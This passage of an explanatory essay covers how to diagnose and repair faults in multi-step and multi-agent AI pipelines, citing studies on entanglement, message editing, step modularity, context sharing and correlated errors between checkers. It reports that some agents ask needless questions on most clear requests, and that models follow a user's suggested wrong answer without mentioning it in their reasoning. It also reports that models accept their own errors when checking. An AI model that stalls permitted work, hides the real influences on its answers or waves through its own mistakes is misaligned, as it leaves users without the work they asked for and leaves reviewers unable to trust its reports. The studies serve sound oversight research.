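| Reranker | Chooses the caption that best fits the image | The choice among the top ten | 73.6% |
| All three | | | 86.9% |

The separate corrections each increased the number of satisfactory captions relative to the starting point, by 18, 3 and 27 per cent. The designers had wrongly expected improving the detector to help more than improving the reranker. All the corrections and evaluations together cost $1,850, probably much less than improving the wrong component would have cost.

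The gains are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since no real reranker would choose as well as a group of people looking at the picture. For 19.2 per cent of the images, most of the workers said that none of the ten captions fitted.

### When no single part is to blame

One caption in the study mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model had put the word into an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. All three components contributed to the mistake, and nobody could say how much each contributed. Nushi and colleagues call this entanglement.

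Entanglement can also hide the benefit of a good repair. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) studied a two-step pipeline that finds a question in a long table and then answers it. One question was "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?", where a true comparison counts as 1, so the answer is 49. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right question but got the comparison wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered without mistakes but could pick the wrong question.

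Using Claude for the first step and Gemini for the second gave perfect accuracy. But a search that changed one model at a time and judged each change by the final answers got stuck at low accuracy, because a better first step barely improves the final answers while the second step still gets the sum wrong. Chen and colleagues avoided this by having another model judge each step's output separately. An overseer with records of what passes between the steps can do the same, and keep a repair that improves its step even if the final result hasn't changed yet.

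### When a correction makes things worse

Another image in the captioning study showed a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and generated a caption about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues call this non-monotonic error, meaning that improving a component can make the result worse.

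Correcting only the activities in the detector's lists reduced the overall share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 57.1 per cent. The language model sometimes turned a correct activity into a nonsensical caption, such as "A woman holding an office".

Correcting a step can also make the result wrong if a later step compensates for the original error. Suppose the rate lookup wrongly records 5 per cent as 5 instead of 0.05, and somebody has set the last step to divide the rate by 100. The bill for €1,000 of manuals is then the correct €50. If a designer corrects the lookup but not the last step, the bill falls to 50 cents.

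Updating the later step as well isn't always enough. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied systems of separately trained models and found that improving one could make a later one worse, even after the later one was retrained. For example, a model might become better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs in nearly the same way. A later model that uses those representations to identify breeds would then have less information for telling breeds apart, however well it was retrained.

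Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, tested models that process images and text by giving them answers to earlier parts of a task and measuring how well they did the last part. On tasks that required reasoning, 10 of 12 models did better with wrong answers to the earlier parts than with none. One possible reason is that a wrong answer still shows the model how to approach the problem.

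These cases seem to be exceptions. Chen and colleagues report that a pipeline's overall performance often rises with the performance of each step, and workers' corrections to each of the captioning system's three components improved the average. An overseer can reasonably expect a correct edit to help, but still has to check the new result.

### Testing two fixes together

A designer can test for entanglement by measuring the gain from two fixes separately and then together. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the separate gains and $G_{12}$ is the gain from both, the interaction is

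$$I = G_{12} - (G_1 + G_2).$$

The table gives three possible outcomes for a pipeline that starts at 60 per cent accuracy. (The figures are illustrative, and gains are in percentage points.)

| First fix | Second fix | Both | Interaction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +5 | +15 | 0 | The fixes work independently |
| +2 | +1 | +20 | +17 | Each fix needs the other |
| +10 | +9 | +11 | −8 | Both fixes mostly repair the same runs |

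In the second row, a designer who tested the fixes one at a time would probably have abandoned both.

The same calculation works for three fixes. In the captioning study, the separate gains of 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points add up to 27.5, and the combined gain was 29.1, so the interaction is only 1.6 points despite the entanglement in individual images. Positive and negative interactions may have cancelled out across the 1,000 images. This calculation and the next are illustrative and do not come from Nushi and colleagues.

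Simple addition also underestimates how well corrections work together when accuracy is already high, because few failures remain for the last one to fix. If each correction had removed its usual share of the failures the others left, the three together would have reached 80.7 per cent. They reached 86.9 per cent, so by this standard they helped one another more than simple addition suggests, probably because the earlier corrections gave the reranker better captions to choose from.

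The main difficulty is the number of tests. With $n$ possible fixes there are $2^n$ combinations, including no fix at all, so testing every combination takes 32 configurations for five fixes and 1,024 for ten. Running each of the 32 configurations five times on each of 40 cases, as Santos did for each way of dividing the tax task, would take 6,400 runs, more than Santos's whole experiment.

The estimates are also noisy, because each interaction between two fixes combines four measured accuracies. With 200 independent runs per configuration and accuracy near 70 per cent, the 95 per cent interval for an interaction is about plus or minus 13 points. A designer would miss most interactions smaller than that.

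It is more practical to test each fix alone, then test pairs only where one step uses the other's record. Hu and colleagues found that supplying the single most useful earlier answer gave 84 per cent of the gain from supplying all of them. That answer was rarely the one models got wrong most often, so a designer can't find the best repair by looking for the least accurate step. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in choosing models and settings, which interact too much for designers to optimise each one separately.

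### Repairing a pipeline that reads research papers

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of diagnosis to early pipelines of large language models. A developer starts with a simple division of the task and compares the results with known answers. The developer then reads the intermediate records to find the failing step, improves it or divides it further, and repeats the process.

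"Iterated Decomposition" applied its method to Elicit, a research assistant that answers questions about scientific papers. The original pipeline chose the most relevant paragraph and then answered from it. After several rounds of changes, accuracy on new papers rose from 25 to 65 per cent for describing the placebo in a medical trial, and from 38 to 69 per cent for questions about language-processing research.

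For a third question, about how well trial participants had kept to their treatment, most of the errors were claims that the paper didn't mention it. In all 51 of these cases, the first step had chosen a paragraph that didn't contain the answer. Supplying the right paragraphs raised accuracy from 53 to 77 per cent, so the first step was worth improving, but improving it could not correct the 23 per cent of answers that were still wrong.

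A better way of choosing paragraphs raised accuracy on this question to 61 per cent. Reppert and colleagues then tried further changes to the choosing step. One read the chosen paragraphs together and pruned them, and another added worked examples. The same pipeline also had to list each paper's experiments and the groups of participants in each.

| Change to the choosing step | Listing experiments | Listing groups | Keeping to treatment |
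|---|---|---|---|
| No further change | 55% | 78% | 61% |
| Pruning | 60% | 70% | 54% |
| Worked examples | 65% | 72% | 55% |
| Both | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| Interaction, in points | −15 | −8 | +10 |

(The last row is an illustrative calculation from their results.) For listing experiments, each change helped on its own, but the two together gave no gain. For the other two questions, each change made the pipeline worse. The interactions may be partly chance, since the first two questions had only 50 test items each and the third had 135, but the table gives little reason to assume that the gains from two sensible improvements will add up.

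The best version left the choosing step unchanged and added worked examples to the answering step. It reached 70, 86 and 70 per cent.

### Editing the messages between agents

Reppert and colleagues knew which steps their pipeline would run, but agents in a system such as Magentic-One make up the plan as they go. An overseer who wants to change one message therefore has to restore the agents to the state they were in when it was sent. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that saves each agent's state before every message so that users can go back, edit a message and let the agents continue from there.

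The restored state is only approximate. For a web page, the tool saves the address and the position on the page, but not everything the site's own programs were doing. It also can't undo actions outside the system, such as sending an email.

Eight people experienced with language models each spent 30 minutes trying to correct a failed run, with a list of its known errors. One task was to find which New York Yankees player had the most walks in the 1977 season and how many at bats he had. Two of the eight got the agents to the right answer.

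Participants made 24 edits. Fourteen gave more specific instructions, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Both successful participants edited messages near the beginning of the run. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading it. Two people are too few to show that early edits work better, though an early edit leaves fewer wrong messages for the agents to read.

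Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had any effect. The agents' replies varied from run to run, and a changed message could get lost among the many unchanged ones. One participant resorted to capital letters to stop an agent from summarising a whole page.

### When the agents don't carry out the edit

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated the process with a system of the same name. The system divides a failed run into attempts, each starting when the agents make a new plan. For each attempt, a language model guesses which step went wrong and rewrites a message or the plan at that point. The agents then run from the edited step three times.

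They tested guesses this way instead of comparing them with human labels because the labels can be uncertain. They reviewed 29 of the runs in Who&When and considered the label uncertain in 14. Of those 14, nine contained several attempts with different mistakes, and seven had no clear error at the labelled step.

The table shows how often the edited runs succeeded. The first three rows are for Magentic-One on questions that mostly need web searches, and the last is for a different agent system on maths problems.

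| Source of the tasks | Attempts edited | Reruns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% |
| GAIA questions in Who&When | 99 | 17.6% |
| Easiest level of GAIA | 63 | 27.5% |
| GSMPlus (maths) | 198 | 49.0% |

Most edits to the web tasks failed to correct the result. Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that work from the final answer. One critiques and rewrites it, and the other adds feedback and gives the agents an extra round. Neither corrected any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When, so going back to the suspected step seems to help. Restarting from the same step without the edit would be a better comparison, because it would show how much of the gain came from the edit.

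For the web tasks, they also classified each original guess by how the reruns with its edit went. A guess counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents followed the edit in at least two reruns but made little progress. It counts as partly validated if the edit led to real progress but not reliable success. The rest are inconclusive, usually because the agents didn't follow the edit.

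| | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA questions in Who&When | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Easiest level of GAIA | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

In one refuted case, the model had attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a file. The edit was an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already done, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, the edit was an instruction to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen.

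A guess can fail the test even when the model identified the right step, if its correction was poor. A validated guess doesn't show that the edited step was the only cause. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same run, as in the six-step tax example.

### Making a correction permanent

No participants in the AGDebugger study changed an agent's standing instructions or model, although the tool allowed both. They seemed worried about breaking something. Ma and colleagues did make permanent changes after studying the cases where DoVer's results were inconclusive, giving the browsing agent a tool for scrolling to the bottom of a page and improving its handling of PDF files. DoVer could then solve three of those cases by editing only messages and plans.

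Changing the model itself safely is harder. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied small agents that ask unnecessary questions. An agent sees three items and a request such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam". It should act if only one draft fits and ask if more than one could. Four of the five models asked on 84 to 90 per cent of the clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, asked on 36 per cent.

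The interventions came from a fixed rule, not a human supervisor. The rule had access to the right item and supplied the correct action. An independent human annotator mostly agreed with the rule's verdicts (0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

To correct single decisions, Zavattari and colleagues shifted the model's internal activations, just before it answered, towards the values typical of acting. On held-out requests, this turned 72 to 100 per cent of the unnecessary questions into actions, depending on the model.

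An automatic version, tested on Qwen2.5-3B, made the change only when the activations indicated that the model recognised the request as clear but was about to ask a question anyway. In three tests of 200 new requests each, failures fell from 91 to 24, from 86 to 17 and from 95 to 16. The agent also acted slightly more often when it should have asked. Instructing the model not to ask unnecessary questions increased the number of interventions in all three tests.

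For a permanent correction, each model was trained on the rule's corrections in two ways. One changed only a band of layers around the point where the model decides whether to ask, and the other changed all layers. A model passed if it needed at most half as many interventions and kept nearly all of its necessary questions and general abilities.

| Model | Tests passed, selected layers | Tests passed, all layers |
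|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The failures show why a designer has to test for more than the original fault. With selected layers, gemma stopped asking any questions, not just the unnecessary ones. With all layers, Qwen asked too few necessary questions and sometimes repeated a question that the user had already answered. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules for predicting which method would suit a new model, and both were wrong. The study covers only one-line tasks and the five of 13 candidate model families whose behaviour suited the experiment, so the proportions may not carry over to larger agents.

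Zavattari and colleagues first considered repairing a different fault. In 45 to 67 per cent of episodes, the agents asked a necessary question, received the answer and then asked again. This happened because the text they received for the second step left out their first question. Adding that question removed the fault completely in both models tested. Training on corrections could have hidden the problem, but it might also have taught the agents never to ask a second question, even when they needed to.

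## When steps share context

The agents that kept repeating their questions had too little context. A step can also have too much, because anything it can read may affect its answer, even if no earlier step meant to pass it on. If a reviewer corrects the record passed between two steps, the result may stay the same because the later step is relying on something else it can read.

### What a step can read

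A step's visible state includes the record it formally receives, but often much more. Suppose the five tax steps share one conversation, a folder of files and a memory that persists between invoices. The table shows what might reach the rate lookup besides the category and the country. (The entries are illustrative.)

| Source | What the rate lookup might find there | After a reviewer corrects the category |
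|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The classification step's remark that the manuals are for a course | The remark is still in the history |
| Shared memory | A note from last month that this supplier sells training | The next run reads the note again |
| Files | The original invoice | The step can still classify the line for itself |
| Tool results | The rate that an earlier attempt looked up for training | The old rate is still there beside the new category |

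In the version of the training manuals case where the supplier and customer are both in country A, the classification step labels the manuals a training service. A reviewer changes the label to "printed matter" and reruns the later steps. The jurisdiction step correctly selects A again. But the rate lookup has access to the invoice, so it relies on the words "training manuals", repeats the classification step's mistake and returns 20 per cent, which leaves the bill at €200.

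The reviewer corrected the right record, but the correction had no effect. If they judge their diagnosis by whether the edit changed the result, they will wrongly conclude that classification was not at fault. The dependency matrix wouldn't show this mistake either.

Extra access can also hide a fault. If the rate lookup reads the invoice correctly, it may return the right rate even if the category is wrong.

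The narrow inputs in Santos's five-worker version avoid both problems.

### Testing whether a step uses only its inputs

Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, developed a test for this kind of hidden influence. They had a language model write its reasoning in the form of a computer program's log, with named steps that had inputs and outputs. No such program existed, and a single model call wrote the whole log, so each step could draw on everything written before it.

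They call a step modular if its output depends only on its declared inputs. For a step of type $f_i$ with inputs $x_i$ and output $y_i$, this means that

$$P(y_i \mid f_i, x_i) = P(y_i \mid \text{everything written before } y_i).$$

One of Cohen and Cohen's tasks was to judge whether a sentence such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is plausible. The model identifies the player's sport, identifies the sport in which people score touchdowns, and compares the two. When Cohen and Cohen removed the player's sport from the inputs of the comparison step, 98.4 per cent of the final answers were still right, compared with 97.4 per cent before the change. The comparison requires both sports, and the model had read the missing one further up in the log.

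They then ran the comparison step by itself, with only the input it still had, and put its answer back into the log. This answer matched the original only 56.8 per cent of the time. But when the model continued the log from there, it often added another comparison step, which could again read both sports. The final answers were right 97.4 per cent of the time, and the only visible difference was that the average log grew from 4.30 steps to 4.65. If a reviewer edits one step of a shared conversation, the model could likewise redo the step and ignore the edit.

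The full test works as follows:

1. Run the task and save the log.
2. Rerun one step with only its declared inputs, and replace its output in the log.
3. Delete everything after that step and let the model continue.
4. Repeat this for many examples, and compare the new logs with the old ones.

The comparison uses three statistics: whether the final answer is right, how many steps the log contains, and which steps appear in which order. Restarting a log halfway can itself change what follows, so Cohen and Cohen also ran a control. For steps where they found a difference, they cut the logs at the same point and let the model continue without changing anything. If this also altered the logs, they called the result unclear.

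| | Language tasks | Algorithmic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Steps reported | 25, from 12 tasks | 7, from 4 tasks |
| Apparently non-modular | 2, both from one task | 1 |
| Likely non-modular | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 | 3 |
| No clear difference | 22 | 2 |

Only one of the 12 language tasks, which was to identify the type of error in a translation from German, had steps that appeared to be non-modular. The algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and matching brackets, gave much less reassuring results. (The "likely" case is doubtful, since the paper's text and table give different figures for it.)

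These differences appeared in the number and order of the steps, not in the accuracy of the final answers, so a designer who compares only final results could easily miss a step that reads more than it should.

A step that passes the test may still be non-modular, because a larger sample might reveal a difference that the test missed. Suppose hidden context affects a step on 5 per cent of inputs. A sample of 30 then has a 21 per cent chance of containing no such input, and a sample with one or two would probably not give a significant result. (This calculation is illustrative, but Cohen and Cohen did use a set with 30 examples per task for the algorithmic steps.) Hidden context could also change a step's output without affecting any of the three statistics.

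A non-modular step is not necessarily bad. Cohen and Cohen could automatically check the answers of 16 steps. The answers were right 97.5 per cent of the time when the steps were within a full log and 91.0 per cent of the time when they were alone, so the surrounding text helped the model.

The main results are for a Claude Sonnet model from June 2024. In a follow-up, *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, an overlapping team, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), trained a small model to write similar logs and then checked the logs automatically. For medical scores that depend on a list of rules, one check was whether the log included an evaluation of every rule. Answers were right 21 per cent of the time when a log failed this check and 47 per cent when it passed.

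On medical formulas, the written arithmetic was wrong in 49 per cent of the logs, but the final answer was right about as often in those logs (84 per cent) as in the rest (83 per cent). Some of the errors may have been too small to matter, because the benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance.

Checks like these can catch a skipped step, but not a step that used something outside its declared inputs. To find out whether a newer model does this, a designer would have to run the modularity test on it.

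### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

A designer can also prevent hidden influence by giving each step its own model call. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured the benefits and drawbacks of this approach in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" compares three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one context before answering. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it also works in one context but writes its reasoning as subquestions and answers. In factored decomposition, a separate call answers each subquestion without seeing the original question, and a final call combines the answers.

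| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after a mistake was added to the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The second row is the closest to a reviewer editing a record. Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted a mistake into one step and had the model regenerate the later ones. With ordinary chain of thought, the answer stayed the same more than 90 per cent of the time. It changed more often when the model wrote its reasoning as subquestions, and slightly more often still when it answered them in separate contexts.

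Even with separate contexts, about two thirds of the answers didn't change after mistakes were inserted. This doesn't mean that two thirds of a reviewer's corrections would fail, because some of those mistakes may not have mattered to the answer, and many questions had only two options.

The third row shows the advantage of separate contexts more clearly. The user suggested a wrong answer with a remark such as "I think the correct answer is B". Dividing the reasoning into subquestions made the model more vulnerable to this when it worked in one context. When separate calls answered the subquestions without seeing the remark, the damage was less than half that for ordinary chain of thought. Some damage remained, probably because the calls that divided the question and combined the answers still saw the remark. The model never mentioned the suggestion in any of the reasoning that Radhakrishnan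 and colleagues read, so a reviewer of the written steps would have seen no sign of its influence.

These gains came with a 4.2-point drop in accuracy compared with ordinary chain of thought, although factored decomposition still did 2.1 points better than answering from worked examples without written reasoning. Part of the drop came from missing information. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense by itself. A hypothetical example is "Was it formed before 2004?" without the name of the band. The model might then repeat the subquestion and still get no useful answer.

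The study used one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3. Current reasoning models produce much longer reasoning and are probably better at writing subquestions that make sense by themselves, so the gain and the loss may not apply to them.

### Whether agents should share everything

Engineers who build agents disagree about how much context to share. Their main concern is getting agents to finish their work reliably. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued for sharing all context.

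In his example, an agent has to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird and gives parts of the work to two subagents. The first misunderstands its part and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game. Copying the original request to both might prevent these misunderstandings, but the bird and the background could still have different visual styles because neither subagent sees what the other is doing.

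Yan's explanation is that actions carry implicit decisions. An agent that draws a green pipe has also chosen a style, even if the choice isn't recorded. He therefore advised developers to share full histories between agents instead of single messages, and to default to one agent working in sequence.

He also describes how coding tools have moved away from splitting edits between two models. In 2024, many of them had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file to match. The small model often misread slight ambiguities in the description, so more systems now have one model decide on the edit and make it.

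A day later, Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which seemed to support the opposite view. In that system, a lead agent divides a research question among subagents that search in parallel, each with its own context. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system did 90.2 per cent better than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal evaluation.

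The system used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. The system therefore used a little under 4 times as many tokens as a single agent, rather than the 15 times that Santos's paper suggests. Part of the gain may come from using more tokens, since token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance on a separate test of web browsing.

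The two posts disagreed less than they seemed to. Anthropic warned that its system was poorly suited to tasks with many dependencies between agents, including most coding. The system also had trouble with vague handovers. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

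Searching is also safer to split among agents than editing. Epoch AI points out that research subagents don't change a shared environment, whereas several coding agents working on the same files can interfere with one another.

The two companies' positions have since moved closer together. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that multi-agent systems now work if only one agent makes changes and the others advise. In one of Cognition's successful arrangements, a second agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change. Cognition found that this worked best when the reviewer was given none of Devin's history.

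Yan gives two reasons. The reviewer has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it may question choices that the coding agent accepted from the user. It also has much less text to read, and models tend to reason less well over long contexts. The coding agent then uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which reported bugs to fix.

Yan's evidence comes from Cognition's own product, and he doesn't report how many bugs a reviewer with the full history would have found. A clean context also can't prevent errors that the reviewer shares with the coding agent because both run on the same model.

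Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, is more cautious than the company's 2025 post might suggest. It recommends starting with a single agent. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. Some teams spent months building a multi-agent system, then found that better prompts for a single agent worked as well.

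The post still recommends a separate context when a subtask produces a lot of text that later work doesn't need. For example, a support agent can have a subagent search more than 2,000 tokens of order history and return a summary of 50 to 100 tokens.

Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) recommends a fresh subagent for reviews, for much the same reason as Yan. When each step needs the full output of earlier ones, it usually recommends a single session. The tax task is like this because nearly every decision uses the earlier ones. But the advice is about getting the work done, and a single session makes it harder to tell afterwards which decision went wrong.

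### When separate contexts are worth their cost

Separate contexts make a fault easier to attribute. If the rate lookup receives only a category and a country, a reviewer can check its answer against those two inputs and rule out everything else. Separate contexts also make corrections more likely to take effect, because the lookup has no other source for the category. But a false record does more harm for the same reason, as Santos found with planted records.

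They also create new faults when a step lacks something it needs. These faults can be easier to find than hidden influence, because a missing input tends to affect every case that needs it, as the omitted invoice lines did in Santos's two-worker version. The faults are more dangerous when the model replaces the missing input with a plausible guess.

Whether this is a good bargain depends partly on how often somebody notices a wrong result. Suppose accuracy without review is 86.0 per cent with one context and 81.8 per cent with separate contexts, as in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' study. Once a reviewer notices a wrong result, suppose they find the faulty step 50 per cent of the time with one context and 90 per cent with separate ones, and that correcting it works 40 and 80 per cent of the time. (The accuracies are real, but the other figures are illustrative.)

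| Wrong results that the reviewer notices | Accuracy after repair, one context | Accuracy after repair, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 81.8% |
| 20% | 86.6% | 84.4% |
| 40% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| 80% | 88.2% | 92.3% |

The two designs perform equally well when the reviewer notices about 41 per cent of wrong results. Below that rate, separating the contexts gives worse results because the reviewer notices too few errors to make up for the lost accuracy. Other figures would give a different threshold, but if separating the contexts lowers accuracy, some review will always be needed to offset the loss.

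### Sharing context without losing track of it

A designer can also share only part of the context, by having each step write down its assumptions where the next step and the reviewer can see them. Before the Flappy Bird subagents started work, for example, each could state the visual style it planned to use, and the lead agent could compare the two. This catches only the decisions that the agents state, and Yan's point is that they make many others implicitly.

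Another option is to let a step request context it lacks. Cognition tried letting a cheaper coding model consult a stronger one. If the cheaper model hadn't read an important file, the stronger one tended to make up theories about it. Yan's remedy was to have the stronger model instruct the cheaper one to read the file and send its question again. In a pipeline, the orchestrator could handle such requests and save them, so a reviewer could see what each step requested and received.

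Steps can also pass on their work in files. Anthropic gives the example of one subagent that writes a software interface design to a file and a second that builds from it. A reviewer can read and edit the file between the two stages. This works only if the second subagent follows the file rather than an older design from elsewhere in the project.

For the tax task, a good compromise might be to let the rate lookup open the invoice but log every item it reads. Santos's test bed already requires designers to declare any fixed reference material, such as the table of exemptions. A log would extend this to everything a step opens during a run. (The entries below are illustrative.)

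| Item the rate lookup opened | Declared input? | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Yes | Second, corrected by the reviewer |
| Country | Yes | Second, rerun after the correction |
| Invoice | No | Original |

If the bill is still wrong after the correction, the reviewer can see that the rate lookup received the new category and also opened the invoice. To find out which one determined the rate, the reviewer can rerun the lookup several times without the invoice. If it then usually returns the reduced rate for printed matter, the invoice probably caused the error.

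The version column matters because correcting a record doesn't remove old copies of it. When a reviewer edits a record, the orchestrator should build a new context for the later steps from the corrected records instead of adding a note to the old conversation. Otherwise the old category, and any reasoning based on it, stays in the context of every later step.

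## When steps run on the same model

Rebuilding the context removes every old copy of a wrong category, but the classification step may still label the manuals a training service when it runs again. Some mistakes come from a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to any text. Steps that run on the same model share those weights, even if their prompts and contexts differ. A checking step may therefore misread an invoice line the same way as the step it checks.

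### How many errors get past a checker

The figures in this subsection are illustrative. Suppose the classification step is wrong on 10 per cent of invoice lines, and a second call checks each category against its line. Suppose also that the checker missed 20 per cent of the planted errors in a trial. If it did as well on the step's own errors, 2 per cent of all lines would end up with an undetected error. But if both calls tend to misread the same descriptions, the checker might miss 60 per cent of the step's errors, leaving undetected errors in 6 per cent of all lines.

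The share of a step's outputs that contain an undetected error is $e \times m$, where $e$ is the step's error rate and $m$ is the share of its errors that the checker misses. The trial measured $m$ on errors the step hadn't made. To measure it properly, a designer has to collect the step's own mistakes and measure what share of them the checker accepts.

Running the model again does help with occasional slips, because its answers vary. It doesn't help with a line that the model nearly always misreads. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, separates the two kinds of error with a simple formula. If every call gets a share $\pi$ of the cases wrong, and each call errs independently at rate $\alpha_0$ on the rest, the chance that all $n$ calls are wrong is

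$$\beta = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha_0^{\,n}.$$

With $\pi$ at 4 per cent and $\alpha_0$ at 6.25 per cent, each call is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

| Calls | All wrong, with shared errors | All wrong, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 1% |
| 3 | 4.02% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4.00% | 0.001% |

Extra calls after the second achieve almost nothing. Voting with a single model worked in MAKER only because the right answer was the most common one for every move.

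### Programs that failed together

Engineers call this common-cause or common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several parts meant to back each other up. A vibration once brought down an aircraft by affecting all three parts of a system designed to keep working if one failed.

Software engineers hoped to avoid the problem with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system runs every version and uses the majority output. The method's reliability calculations assume that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in a journal in January 1986.

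Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students agreed not to discuss their work, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the others were right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, a figure calculated from the published test statistic.

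Some of the shared faults were mistakes anybody might make. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Programs from the two universities had failures in common, so having the same teacher can't be the cause.

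About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the ones people tend to share. A pipeline's automatic checks could have the same effect, since they catch malformed records but let plausible misreadings through.

Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper claims only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli add that for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment can establish that versions fail independently, and that the arguments for independence are too weak to treat it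 as an axiom.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. A range of agents and models wrote 48 programs in three languages. Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected.

Voting still helped a lot. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a group of three on 131, and 68 per cent of the possible groups never failed. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Changing the model wouldn't remove that cause. For example, any model will have trouble with printed training material if the tax pipeline's list of categories has no entry for it.

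### Fresh contexts with the same weights

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fresh context makes a model a better judge of its own work. Six small open models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them.

Every model was more likely to accept its own errors. After allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the judge had produced it. If a checker accepts 20 per cent of other models' errors, odds ratios in that range imply that it accepts 37 to 68 per cent of its own. The figure of 60 per cent in the tax example is therefore plausible. (This conversion is illustrative.)

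Even when the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79 per cent of the time. Jin and colleagues also let models use their own verdicts as feedback for five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67 to 96 per cent of the initially wrong answers were still wrong after the last round, with the checker's approval, and at most 6 per cent were now right.

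The models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general image questions. A larger model checking tax categories may do much better, though GPT-4 also accepted most of its own faulty programs in the repair study.

### The same wrong answers from different models

One remedy is to run the checker on a different model. How much this helps depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

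*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It did this for every pair of models on two public leaderboards.

| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
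| Actual agreement | 42.3% | 60.0% |

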